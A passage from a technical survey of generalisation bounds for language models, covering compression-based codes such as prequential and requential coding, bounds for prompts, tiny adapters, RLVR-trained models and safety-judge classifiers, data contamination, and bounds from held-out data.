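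The increase is guaranteed to shrink with model size only if T grows more slowly than √N. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², T grows like log N, and larger models are much easier to quantise. If it is proportional to 1/√i instead, T grows like N^0.75, and T²/N rises with size. Finzi and colleagues conclude only that T grows sublinearly, which is true in both cases. They show the spectrum only for the 70-million-parameter model, so we can't tell from it how T changes with N. The argument makes the measured fall in the quantisation gap plausible, but doesn't establish that it will continue.

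Even if it does continue, rounding can tighten the bound only by a limited amount. At one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.035, and C log V and √(2C) still add up to about 0.64 nats. For the certified gap to vanish with scale, the code's length must depend on what the model has learned instead of on how many weights it has. Finzi and colleagues estimate from training-loss curves that this information grows more slowly than the parameter count. Their estimate is not a valid code, but Qiu and colleagues later found the same trend with a valid one.

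## Measuring how much information a trained model holds

Suppose a network with a billion random weights from a known seed is trained on ten short documents. The seed, the training program and the documents are enough to rebuild the trained model exactly, so it has a description of perhaps a few dozen kilobytes. This short description is not apparent from the weights. Training shifts most of them slightly, and, as Qiu and colleagues note, the result typically has neither the many zeros nor the low-rank structure that a compressor could exploit. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) estimates that a weight stored in 16 bits holds about 10 to 12 bits of information. At 10 bits per weight, this model's file would take up 1.25 gigabytes, and even at one bit per weight, 125 megabytes.

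The bounds for Pythia and LLaMA used files of weights, so their penalties grew with the number of weights, even if the model had learned little. Researchers instead encode the training run to get a description whose length depends on how much the model has learned.

### Prequential coding

The statistician Philip Dawid introduced prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding in 1984. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, so a token with a predicted probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides then train on it in exactly the same way, which keeps their copies identical. They repeat this for every batch. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, although the sender never sent any weights.

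The length of the message is the sum of the losses on all tokens, each measured just before the model trains on it, which is the area under the training-loss curve. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used such a code to send the labels of the MNIST digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length at log₂ 10 bits per label. The network they trained in the process classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

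Text takes many more bits to encode. If a model with 100 million parameters trains on 2 billion tokens at an average loss of 5 bits, the message is 10 billion bits long, or 100 bits per parameter. Most of these bits have nothing to do with the model, because even a perfect predictor can't determine which of several plausible words an author chose. Every token adds bits for this uncertainty, even if the model learns nothing from it.

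### Subtracting the cost of the data

An obvious remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to send the same text with the finished model. If the final loss on the text in the example is 4.6 bits per token, sending it would take 9.2 billion bits, which leaves 800 million bits for the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the loss curve but above the final loss. The area is small, as it should be, both for random text, where the loss never falls, and for an endlessly repeated phrase, where it falls almost at once. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the loss on test data instead, so information that helps only on the training text doesn't count.

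Finzi and colleagues computed the difference for the Pythia models at 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, a good fit was

> estimated information = 6 × 10⁵ × N^0.5 bits

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. This comes to about 72 bits per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 7 for the one with 6.9 billion. The first figure is more than four times the size of the model's own 16-bit weights, so the estimate is far too high for small models. But it grows more slowly than a file of weights, and the two curves should cross at about 20 to 30 billion parameters for four-bit weights. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion.

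The slow growth follows from the shape of the loss curve. Suppose the loss after k tokens exceeds its eventual floor by B/k^β, as scaling laws for language models predict. Adding up this excess over D tokens, and subtracting D times its final value, gives approximately

> B × β/(1 − β) × D^(1 − β)

With β = 0.37, the estimated information grows as D^0.63, so the information per token shrinks as 1/D^0.37. This happens because the model learns less from later tokens than from earlier ones. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the loss curve has that shape.

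The difference can't go into a generalisation bound, because no one has a file of that length from which to rebuild the model. The argument for it is that, for shortest descriptions, the length for the model alone equals the length for text and model together, minus the length for the text given the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the measured losses give only upper limits on both lengths in the subtraction, and the difference between two upper limits isn't an upper limit. Suppose the shortest description of text and model together takes 100 bits. The text takes 80 bits with the model's predictions, but a cleverer program could extract it from the same weights in 60. The subtraction then gives 20 bits for a model that really needs 40, so a bound computed from the 20 bits could be false.

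Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found a condition under which the difference does limit a description length, at least on average. Their code for classifiers gives the shortest descriptions to the weights that training most often produces on the given inputs. The condition is that the trained network assigns the training labels at least as much probability as someone would who knew the inputs, the final weights and how both were produced. This is plausible for networks that fit their labels almost perfectly, but doubtful for a language model, whose loss after one pass through the training data is still several bits per token. Yang and colleagues name large-scale pretraining as a case where the assumption is harder to justify.

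Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. However, the bound on test error that Yang and colleagues derive from it is always vacuous. The bound includes the information needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and this alone makes the permitted failure probability smaller than the chance that a random split puts every error in the test set.

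### Sending a selection instead of a text

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids both the bits spent on the text and the subtraction. The receiver needs only a good model, not the particular text that trained it. Other text from the same source would have trained a model about as good, so the sender can choose whichever text takes the fewest bits to transmit.

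The method uses two models. The student is the model that the receiver will rebuild. The teacher, which only the sender has, trains on real text in the usual way. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Both sides start with the same student, the same random seed and the same rule for updating the weights.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Because of the shared seed, both sides can produce the same series.
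3. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate, with a rule that makes the selected batch as random as a fresh sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
5. The receiver regenerates the candidate, and both sides train the student on it. They then return to step 2 with the updated student.

The list of transmitted numbers is the file that describes the final student. The student trains only on text it generated, but it still learns because the selection favours text to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does.

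Step 3 relies on relative entropy coding. For example, suppose that only "dawn" and "noon" can follow the context "The ship sailed at". The student gives each word a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives "dawn" 3/4 and "noon" 1/4. The sender goes down a list of the student's proposals until it accepts one, accepting every "dawn" but each "noon" only with probability 1/3. Each proposal has a probability of 1/2 of being an accepted "dawn" and 1/6 of being an accepted "noon", so the accepted word is "dawn" three times out of four, as it would be if it came from the teacher. If the list begins "noon", "dawn", "noon" and the sender rejects the first "noon", it accepts the "dawn" and sends the number 2. The receiver can then look up the second proposal without needing the teacher.

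The theoretical minimum cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's:

> KL(teacher, student) = ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.19 bits

By comparison, using the student's probabilities to send a chosen word takes one bit. If the two models agreed completely, the sender would always take the first proposal and the divergence would be zero, no matter how unpredictable the text was.

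There is no saving on a single word, since the number of the accepted proposal in this example takes about 1.4 bits. The saving comes from selecting whole batches, with a better selection rule than the simple one above. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average length of a message is then at most

> KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

where KL is the divergence for the whole batch. For 500,000 words like the one in the example, this is 94,400 bits plus an overhead of 38, compared with 500,000 bits for sending the words directly. The description length of the student is therefore roughly the sum of the divergences over all training steps.

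On real text, the divergence per token is roughly the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's. The total is the area between their loss curves, whereas prequential coding counts the entire area under one curve. The two models start out identical and use the same architecture and settings, so the area between the curves can stay small throughout training.

Qiu and colleagues shrink it further in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps so that the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. They also reset the teacher to a copy of the student at intervals, then train it on real text until it regains its previous loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than the old teacher was. These choices can depend on the data without invalidating the bound, because the receiver needs only the numbers and the rules that both sides fixed in advance.

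### Code lengths for text and images

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens from one of three sources. They split OpenWebText into single characters, with a vocabulary of 96. They converted the small images in CIFAR-5M to greyscale and fed them to the model pixel by pixel. For FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, they used GPT-2's vocabulary.

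On all three datasets, requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store these models' weights at 32-bit precision. The requential code was below 400 million bits, or four bits per parameter, and well below that on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. It was also shorter than the estimate from the subtraction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* had likewise found that the subtraction typically gave a value several times larger than the requential code. The two were well correlated across datasets, so the subtraction, which takes less compute, may still be good enough for ranking datasets.

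Larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. The researchers trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb. They recorded the length of each model's code when the model matched the final loss of the smallest model in the comparison. The code became shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, and for the largest models it dropped far below one bit per parameter. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target loss after fewer selections.

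Ensembles had the same advantage. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight 77-million-parameter models on FineWeb and averaged each group's predictions. All models in a group trained on the same selected text, so a single list of numbers described the whole group. The averaged predictions were closer to the teacher's than a single model's were, and larger groups needed shorter lists to match a single model's loss, even though a file of eight sets of weights would be eight times as long as a file of one.

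These comparisons use upper limits, so they don't prove that a small model holds more information than a large one with the same loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the large models' advantage comes from the extra computation needed to decode them. They think it plausible that small models would compress further if a larger model encoded their training text.

### The resulting bounds

The code length replaces the size of the quantised file in the variance-based bound, and D is the number of real tokens the teacher trained on. The empirical risk is the student's loss on those tokens, which the student never trained on.

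For models trained on 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, the bound fell from 1.51 nats per character at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million. Uniform guessing among 96 characters gives 4.56 nats. These figures are not comparable with losses per GPT-2 token, which usually covers several characters. When Qiu and colleagues instead trained each model on 20 characters per parameter, the certified gap at 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats. Under the formula, that gap corresponds to at most about half a bit per parameter, while four bits would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats.

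On FineWeb and CIFAR-5M, Qiu and colleagues compared their requential bound with one based on idealised quantisation, which stores every weight in four bits with no increase in loss. Real quantisation does worse than this. At 20 tokens per parameter, the requential bound was still tighter for models with up to a billion parameters, and it improved as the models grew. The requential code used roughly one bit per parameter instead of four.

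The guarantee applies only to the student, so to certify an existing model such as LLaMA2, researchers would have to train a student to imitate it, and even then the bound would not apply to LLaMA2 itself. SubLoRA had a much worse form of this limitation, since its certified model lost 6.18 bits per token compared with the ordinary one. With a student and teacher, a short code is possible only if the student stays close to its teacher throughout training, so the certified model is nearly as good as the uncertified one.

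Nobody could produce the actual file for a large model in a reasonable time, because the sender must examine about 2^D candidates, where D is the divergence in bits. For the batch of 500,000 words, that would be about 2^94,400 candidates. Using smaller blocks makes the search feasible but lengthens the code. A block with a divergence of 20 bits requires about a million candidates and has an overhead of up to 14 bits. Decoding is no harder than ordinary training, because the receiver generates only the selected text.

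For this reason Qiu and colleagues never ran the encoder. They sampled text directly from the teacher, trained the student on it and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. This is enough for a generalisation bound, because the theorem only requires a short description to exist. A student trained this way also has the same probability distribution as one rebuilt from messages. The formula gives average message lengths, so an actual file could be longer. For a 100-million-parameter model on FineWeb, Qiu and colleagues estimate that the excess is less than 1% with 99% probability.

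The file also retains the messages that taught the student something, even if training on new text later overwrites what it learned. The file can therefore only grow during training, even during repeated passes over the same text, and the final weights may hold much less information than the file's length suggests.

### Whether bounds improve with model size

The papers appear to disagree about size. Lotfi and colleagues concluded from their first bounds that larger language models are more compressible and generalise better, but the bounds in their follow-up paper get worse as models grow. Qiu and colleagues again find an improvement. All the bounds in this table compare models on a fixed amount of data:

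| Bound | What the description encodes | Smaller model | Larger model | Uniform guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lotfi and colleagues, GPT-2 with SubLoRA | A short trained vector | 12.12 bits (124M) | 12.01 bits (849M) | 15.62 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, quantised GPT-2 | Every weight | 7.61 bits (124M) | 10.47 bits (774M) | 15.62 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight | Every weight | 4.28 bits (7B) | 6.14 bits (70B; 6.39 in the paper's summary table) | 14.97 bits |
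| Qiu and colleagues, OpenWebText characters | Selections during training | 2.18 bits (1.7M) | 1.99 bits (247M) | 6.58 bits |

The SubLoRA results are weak evidence that the bounds improve with model size. The four larger models all had slightly better bounds than the smallest, but the best bound was for the model with 458 million parameters rather than the largest, and the bounds on top-1 error show no trend. Lotfi and colleagues tried fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds may exist for them. But SubLoRA encodes only a vector whose length the researchers choose, so we can learn little from it about how much information ordinary training puts into a large model.

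The other results differ because their descriptions count different things. For the OpenWebText models trained on 2 billion characters, a file with four bits per parameter would make C log V and √(2C) add up to 0.08 nats at 1.7 million parameters and 2.39 nats at 247 million. The larger model's lower training loss can't offset that increase. The requential bound for the 247-million-parameter model is 1.38 nats (1.99 bits), including the training loss. A larger model trained on the same text may still absorb more information in total, but the requential bound's penalty for that information grows by less than the training loss falls.

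When data grows in proportion to the model, as it did for the Pythia bounds, the certified generalisation gap from a file of weights levels off as models get larger. With requential coding, the certified gap keeps shrinking because the description length per parameter falls as a power of model size, as Finzi and colleagues had estimated.

The requential results show that the guarantee can improve as models get larger, both on fixed data and at 20 tokens per parameter. The prediction that the gap would eventually vanish is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the five largest models on each dataset. The largest of these has a billion parameters, one seventieth as many as LLaMA2-70B.

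## Bounds for fine-tuned models

Most people use a pretrained language model with a prompt or after fine-tuning it for a particular task. A bound for such a model can treat the pretrained model as part of the decoder, so the description has to contain only the prompt or the weight update. This description can be a few thousand bits long, or even under a hundred, so fewer than a thousand examples are sometimes enough for a non-vacuous bound.

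The bound then limits the error on the new task, such as solving fresh maths problems, but doesn't explain how the pretrained model became good at maths. It also holds only if the pretrained model is independent of the sample of problems, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the public web.

### Prompts

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) computes bounds for prompts to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors. To build a classifier, someone writes a text for each class, such as "This is a dog" and "This is a cat", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image's vector. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the description of the hypothesis contains only the texts, which makes it very short.

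The researchers built each class's prompt one token at a time, trying many candidates from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and keeping whichever gave the lowest training error. For the prior, they weighted each prompt by the probability that a separate language model, LLaMA-7B, assigns to its text, so ordinary phrases have short descriptions.

On CIFAR-10, the best prompts had a training error of 2.3%, a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%. On ImageNet, prompts that other people had written by hand had a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%. The best earlier ImageNet bound with a prior independent of the images was about 93%. The new bound implies a description of about 20 bits for each of the 1,000 classes. If all tokens had equal weight, the description would take about 156 bits per class and the bound would be 44.8%.

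The search for these prompts also couldn't fit random labels. As the researchers replaced more of the CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones, training accuracy fell together with test accuracy. With only 20 images per class, the bound on CIFAR-10 test error was 63.4%, which is loose but below the 90% error of random guessing. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a lower test error than the prompts (3.8% compared with 13.8%), but its bound was vacuous, at 259%.

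Longer prompts need more data to generalise. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's performance carries over to new examples if the number of training examples is much larger than the prompt's length. It also proves that performance may not carry over when the two are similar, since a prompt that long could list the training answers. For small samples, a uniform prior over prompts easily makes the bound vacuous, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) proposes priors that capture structure in the data.

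### TinyLoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning methods produce updates that are too long for this purpose. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million numbers for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a much smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It changes a frozen weight matrix W to

> W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

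U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into components ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest. The r × r matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the u numbers in v. Several weight matrices can share the same v, and if all of them do, a single number can determine the whole update.

Morris and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Reinforcement learning with only 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes, raised its accuracy on the validation problems from 76% to 91%. An update this short adds only about ten percentage points to a bound computed from 7,500 examples with the description-length formula. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it makes the model learn every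 token of a solution, including incidental wording, while a right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit per answer.

They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. In another evaluation in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. This supports their suggestion and means that much of the apparent gain depends on how the model is tested.

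### Chance in the tasks and in the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates several answers to each task, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The program might compare a final number with the known solution or run tests on generated code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained this way. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the model's accuracy. The bound is a lower limit on accuracy, so higher values are better.

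A model's loss on a given document is fixed, but a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its measured accuracy therefore depends both on which tasks are in the sample and on chance during generation. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method, which rewrites sampling as a deterministic function of noise.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The Gumbel-max method adds an independent random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If each random number is −log(−log U), with U uniform between 0 and 1, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. For example, if the model gives "dawn" a probability of 3/4 and "noon" 1/4, the score of "dawn" is higher by log 3, or about 1.10. The method picks "noon" only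 if its random number exceeds that of "dawn" by more than 1.10, which happens a quarter of the time.

Suppose someone draws all the random numbers for a whole answer in advance. The answer is then a fixed function of the task, the noise and the model, and the noise has the same distribution whichever model one uses. A union bound can therefore cover all models at once, as in the description-length theorem. For m tasks, n answers per task and a description of C(h) bits, the result is:

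> With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once:
>
> expected reward ≥ average reward − (1 + 1/√n) √[ (C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h) + log 2/δ) / 2m ]

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice. The 1 in the first bracket comes from applying it to the m tasks, with each task's reward averaged over all possible noise, and the 1/√n comes from applying it to the mn generated answers. The theorem also covers tasks in which the model queries a database several times before answering, as long as the database's replies are deterministic.

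Zhu and colleagues generated n = 64 answers per task, so chance during generation makes the margin only an eighth larger. Even this increase is larger than necessary, because they generated the answers after training, which therefore can't have fitted the model to the noise. Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model would have been enough for this part, without the Gumbel-max method or a description-length term.

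### From a teacher to a kilobyte

The bound needs a model that is accurate and has a short description. Zhu and colleagues obtain one in three steps, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a newer Alibaba model with four billion parameters:

1. They train a teacher by RLVR, using a large LoRA adapter of rank 64.
2. They train a student that has only a TinyLoRA adapter. The student writes its own answers, and the training signal at each token is how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. This is called on-policy distillation.
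3. They round the numbers in the student's adapter to five allowed values.

The description contains the student's 3,984 adapter numbers, 16 for each of 249 weight matrices, compressed with arithmetic coding. Each number takes one of five values, and another 84 bits record what those values are and how many there are. The description leaves out the teacher because the bound holds for any training method.

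The researchers did this separately for four kinds of task: maths problems from school to olympiad level, programming tasks with tests, general-knowledge questions from fields such as medicine and law, and questions to translate into the database language SQL. They estimated each average reward on 4,096 randomly chosen tasks, which adds a margin for subsampling. With their sample sizes and description lengths, the formula gives these margins for δ = 0.05, in percentage points:

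| Domain | Tasks | Description (bits) | Margin for new tasks | Margin for generation | Margin for subsampling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The reported certified accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the bounds certify an improvement from training. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their adapters were on average 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers'. The certified models are therefore usable, unlike the first certified GPT-2.

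Zhu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method were necessary. When they trained the TinyLoRA adapter by RLVR without a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. Even with a smaller base model of two billion parameters, the LoRA adapter's bounds were only slightly better than guessing and below the base model's own accuracy.

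It's less clear what the students learned. The largest gain was on SQL, where the certified accuracy was about 56% and the base model's accuracy was about 4%. An answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, so some of the gain could come from learning the format. The adapter trained on maths also raised certified accuracy on general knowledge by 25.9 points over the base model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on maths produces broadly transferable representations. But both domains require the final answer in the same kind of box, so the shared format could explain part of this transfer.

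The training settings also weaken the bounds as an explanation. Each run had 200 steps with 64 tasks per step, so it used at most 12,800 tasks, or under 3% of even the smallest dataset. Most of the tasks in the "training sample" were therefore new to the student, and its average reward was already close to a test score. The bound is still valid, but a test on the unused tasks would have given a tighter guarantee without any charge for the adapter's description. (The LLaMA2 bounds on Amber may have the same weakness.)

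### Safety judges

A safety judge is a model that classifies another model's outputs as safe or unsafe, for example so that a company can block the unsafe ones. In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues published bounds for five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard families. They adapted each judge to four public datasets by ordinary supervised training of small adapters. The bounds cover new examples from the same source, so a company that changes the model that writes the responses, or that model's system prompt, has to compute a new bound.

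A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a less variable error than one that is wrong half the time, and Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of this. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a bound of Catoni's type, as Zhou and colleagues did for ImageNet. For n examples, empirical risk R̂ and a description-length term K in nats, it is

> R(h) ≤ the minimum over λ > 0 of [ 1 − exp( −(λR̂ + K + log((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

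The older Catoni bound requires λ to be fixed in advance. This version holds for all λ at once, so the researchers can pick the best value after seeing the data. It was about 1.5 percentage points tighter on average than the square-root formula.

With samples this small, every part of the description matters. Lamb and colleagues start from a version of TinyLoRA in which all the weight matrices in a layer share their trainable numbers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. But the usual way of rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, to convert the rounded numbers back to their original size. The 32 scales add 512 bits, bringing the adapter to 576. Their method, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for all layers, which shortens the adapter to 80 bits.

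The smallest dataset, Egida, has 792 training examples. For a judge with a training error of 15%, the formula gives a bound of about 65% with the 576-bit adapter and 34% with the 80-bit one, which uses the shared scale. These figures leave out a few bits for the random seed and the choice of settings. Random guessing between two labels has an error of 50%, so in this example the bound is informative only with the shared scale.

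The table gives the range across the five judges, with δ = 0.05. The test errors are for the rounded adapters.

| Dataset | Training examples | Bound on error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
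| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bound is within two percentage points of the test error for every judge, about as tight as any in this literature. The bound for ordinary LoRA is always 100% because its adapters take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on this dataset. The bound depends much less on the size of the judge than on the size of the adapter.

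A company would still have a reason to prefer the uncertified judges, because on Egida ordinary LoRA makes far fewer errors on test examples than LoRA-GT. The results tables leave out the judges' error before adaptation, so they don't show how much an 80-bit update improved a judge that Meta or Alibaba had already trained for the same kind of work.

Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier risk, the expected squared difference between the judge's probability for a label and the outcome (0 or 1). A judge that always gives a probability of one half has a Brier risk of 0.25. On Egida, the LoRA-GT bounds range from 0.307 to 0.337, so they are vacuous by the standard of random guessing, although Lamb and colleagues describe them as non-vacuous too. On the two largest datasets, all of them are below 0.25.

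### When the base model has seen the questions

All these bounds assume that the base model is independent of the sample. Lamb and colleagues point out that it needn't be independent of the source of the data. A model may have been trained on thousands of other maths problems, and that training is why a short update is enough. But if its pretraining data included the problems in the sample, the decoder may already contain their answers, and the description length doesn't count them.

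If a base model had stored the answers to all 456,285 maths tasks, an update of a few bits could be enough to make it produce them, for instance by switching it to the right format. Its accuracy on the sample would be 100% and the margin tiny, although it might fail on every new problem. The student's adapter has only one bit for every 59 tasks, so it can't hold the answers, but the base model's four billion parameters might hold them.

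Partial contamination can also invalidate the bound. Suppose the base model has seen half of the tasks in the sample, and the tuned model solves 80% of these but only 50% of new ones. Its accuracy on the sample is 65%. Subtracting the margin of 10.9 points for mathematics gives a lower bound of 54%, which is higher than the true accuracy of 50% on new tasks.

The papers treat this risk differently. Akinwande and colleagues call independence a strong assumption that their experiments may violate, because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers, which found that overlap with evaluation datasets had only a small effect. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their datasets being in the judges' training data. This is weak reassurance, since BeaverTails came out in 2023, two years before Qwen3Guard. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss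 contamination, although many of their questions come from datasets that were public for years before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026.

Some evidence of the problem comes from an earlier generation of the same models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 was susceptible to contamination on widely used benchmarks. Other researchers had reported that even random or incorrect rewards could improve models' scores. Wu and colleagues tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvements. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They mention exposure to similar problems during pretraining as a possible reason, though differences in architecture could also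 explain it.

The published bounds may still be true, since Qwen3.5 is a different model and nobody has measured how much of the four samples was in its pretraining data. But the theorem requires independence, so the certified accuracies depend on an unverified assumption about that data. Adding the base model to the description would remove the assumption, but at two bits per parameter Qwen3.5-4B takes eight billion bits, far too many for a non-vacuous bound with half a million tasks.

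A better solution is to use tasks that can't be in the base model's training data, because people wrote them after the model's release or never published them. Zhu and colleagues expect companies to specialise open models on their own internal data, and the assumption is much easier to defend for such data.

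## Guarantees from held-out data, surrogate models and internal features

When researchers measure a model's loss on documents that played no part in training or in choosing the model, the bound needs no charge for the model's description. For n such held-out documents with an average loss of R̂_test(h), Hoeffding's inequality gives

> With probability at least 1 − δ: R(h) ≤ R̂_test(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/δ) / 2n ]

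*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses a version of this theorem as the starting point for the more complicated bounds. The theorem has no complexity term, so its margin is the same for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with ten.

With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, GPT-2's vocabulary and light prediction smoothing (α = 0.01), Δ is 22.25 bits and the margin is 0.27 bits per token. If the ordinary 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had its usual validation loss of 4.35 bits on these documents, its population risk would be at most 4.64 bits. The compression bounds for GPT-2 models of this size were 12.12 bits for new documents and 7.61 bits for contexts in the sample.

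Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee only slowly. If a developer scores 10,000 models on the same documents and keeps the best, the union bound adds log 10,000 to log 1/δ, and the margin rises from 0.27 to 0.55 bits.

John Langford described an even tighter version for error rates in 2005. It is the largest true error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still have a probability of at least δ. For a model that makes 100 errors on 10,000 examples, this bound is about 1.2%, compared with 2.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

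### The running loss as a test

Training a language model on a single pass over its corpus provides a test of this kind at every step. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes a single pass as standard for recent language models. Training software computes the loss on each new batch before updating the weights, so the model has not yet learned from that batch. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that the estimate is unbiased because the weights are independent of the batch, and that this independence disappears after the first pass. Computing the loss before the update also matters because, in that thesis's experiments on CIFAR-10, a training step changed the loss on its own batch far more than the loss on other training images or on test images.

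Azuma's inequality turns the running loss into a guarantee. Let hₖ be the model just before it trains on document k. Given everything that came before, document k is a fresh draw, so the expected loss of hₖ on it is R(hₖ), and the difference between this and the actual loss is a martingale difference. For m documents, with probability at least 1 − δ,

> average of R(hₖ) ≤ average running loss + Δ √[ (log 1/δ) / 2m ]

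With eight million documents and the same smoothing, the margin is about 0.01 bits per token. The guarantee bounds the true population risk, so it covers new documents, and it again involves no description length.

The guarantee covers the average of all the models produced during training, though, including the bad early ones. Averaging over only the last 100,000 documents widens the margin to 0.09 bits and leaves only models that are probably close to the final one. The argument also requires the data loader to keep all the pieces of a document in the same batch. Otherwise, the model may already have trained on the first half of a page when it is tested on the second.

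The argument fails when training data is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues used training loss as their main measure when they worked out compute-optimal training. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used loss on held-out text instead, because its models trained for several passes and those with less unique text reached a lower training loss by overfitting. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with 100 passes over a corpus 40 times smaller than the compute-optimal amount. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose for the rest of training.

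### What a compression bound adds

Compression bounds need no held-out data. They also base the guarantee on a property of the model, its short description, whereas a test score is equally good evidence whether or not anyone understands the model.

The first advantage matters little in pretraining, because holding out ten thousand documents, about 0.1% of OpenWebText, would hardly affect the model. It should matter more when examples are scarce, as with the safety judges that Lamb and colleagues certified without held-out data. But even on Egida, with 792 training examples, their bounds are at least 15 percentage points above the measured test errors. Holding out 200 of those examples would have given a margin of about 9 points by Hoeffding's inequality, but left a quarter fewer for training.

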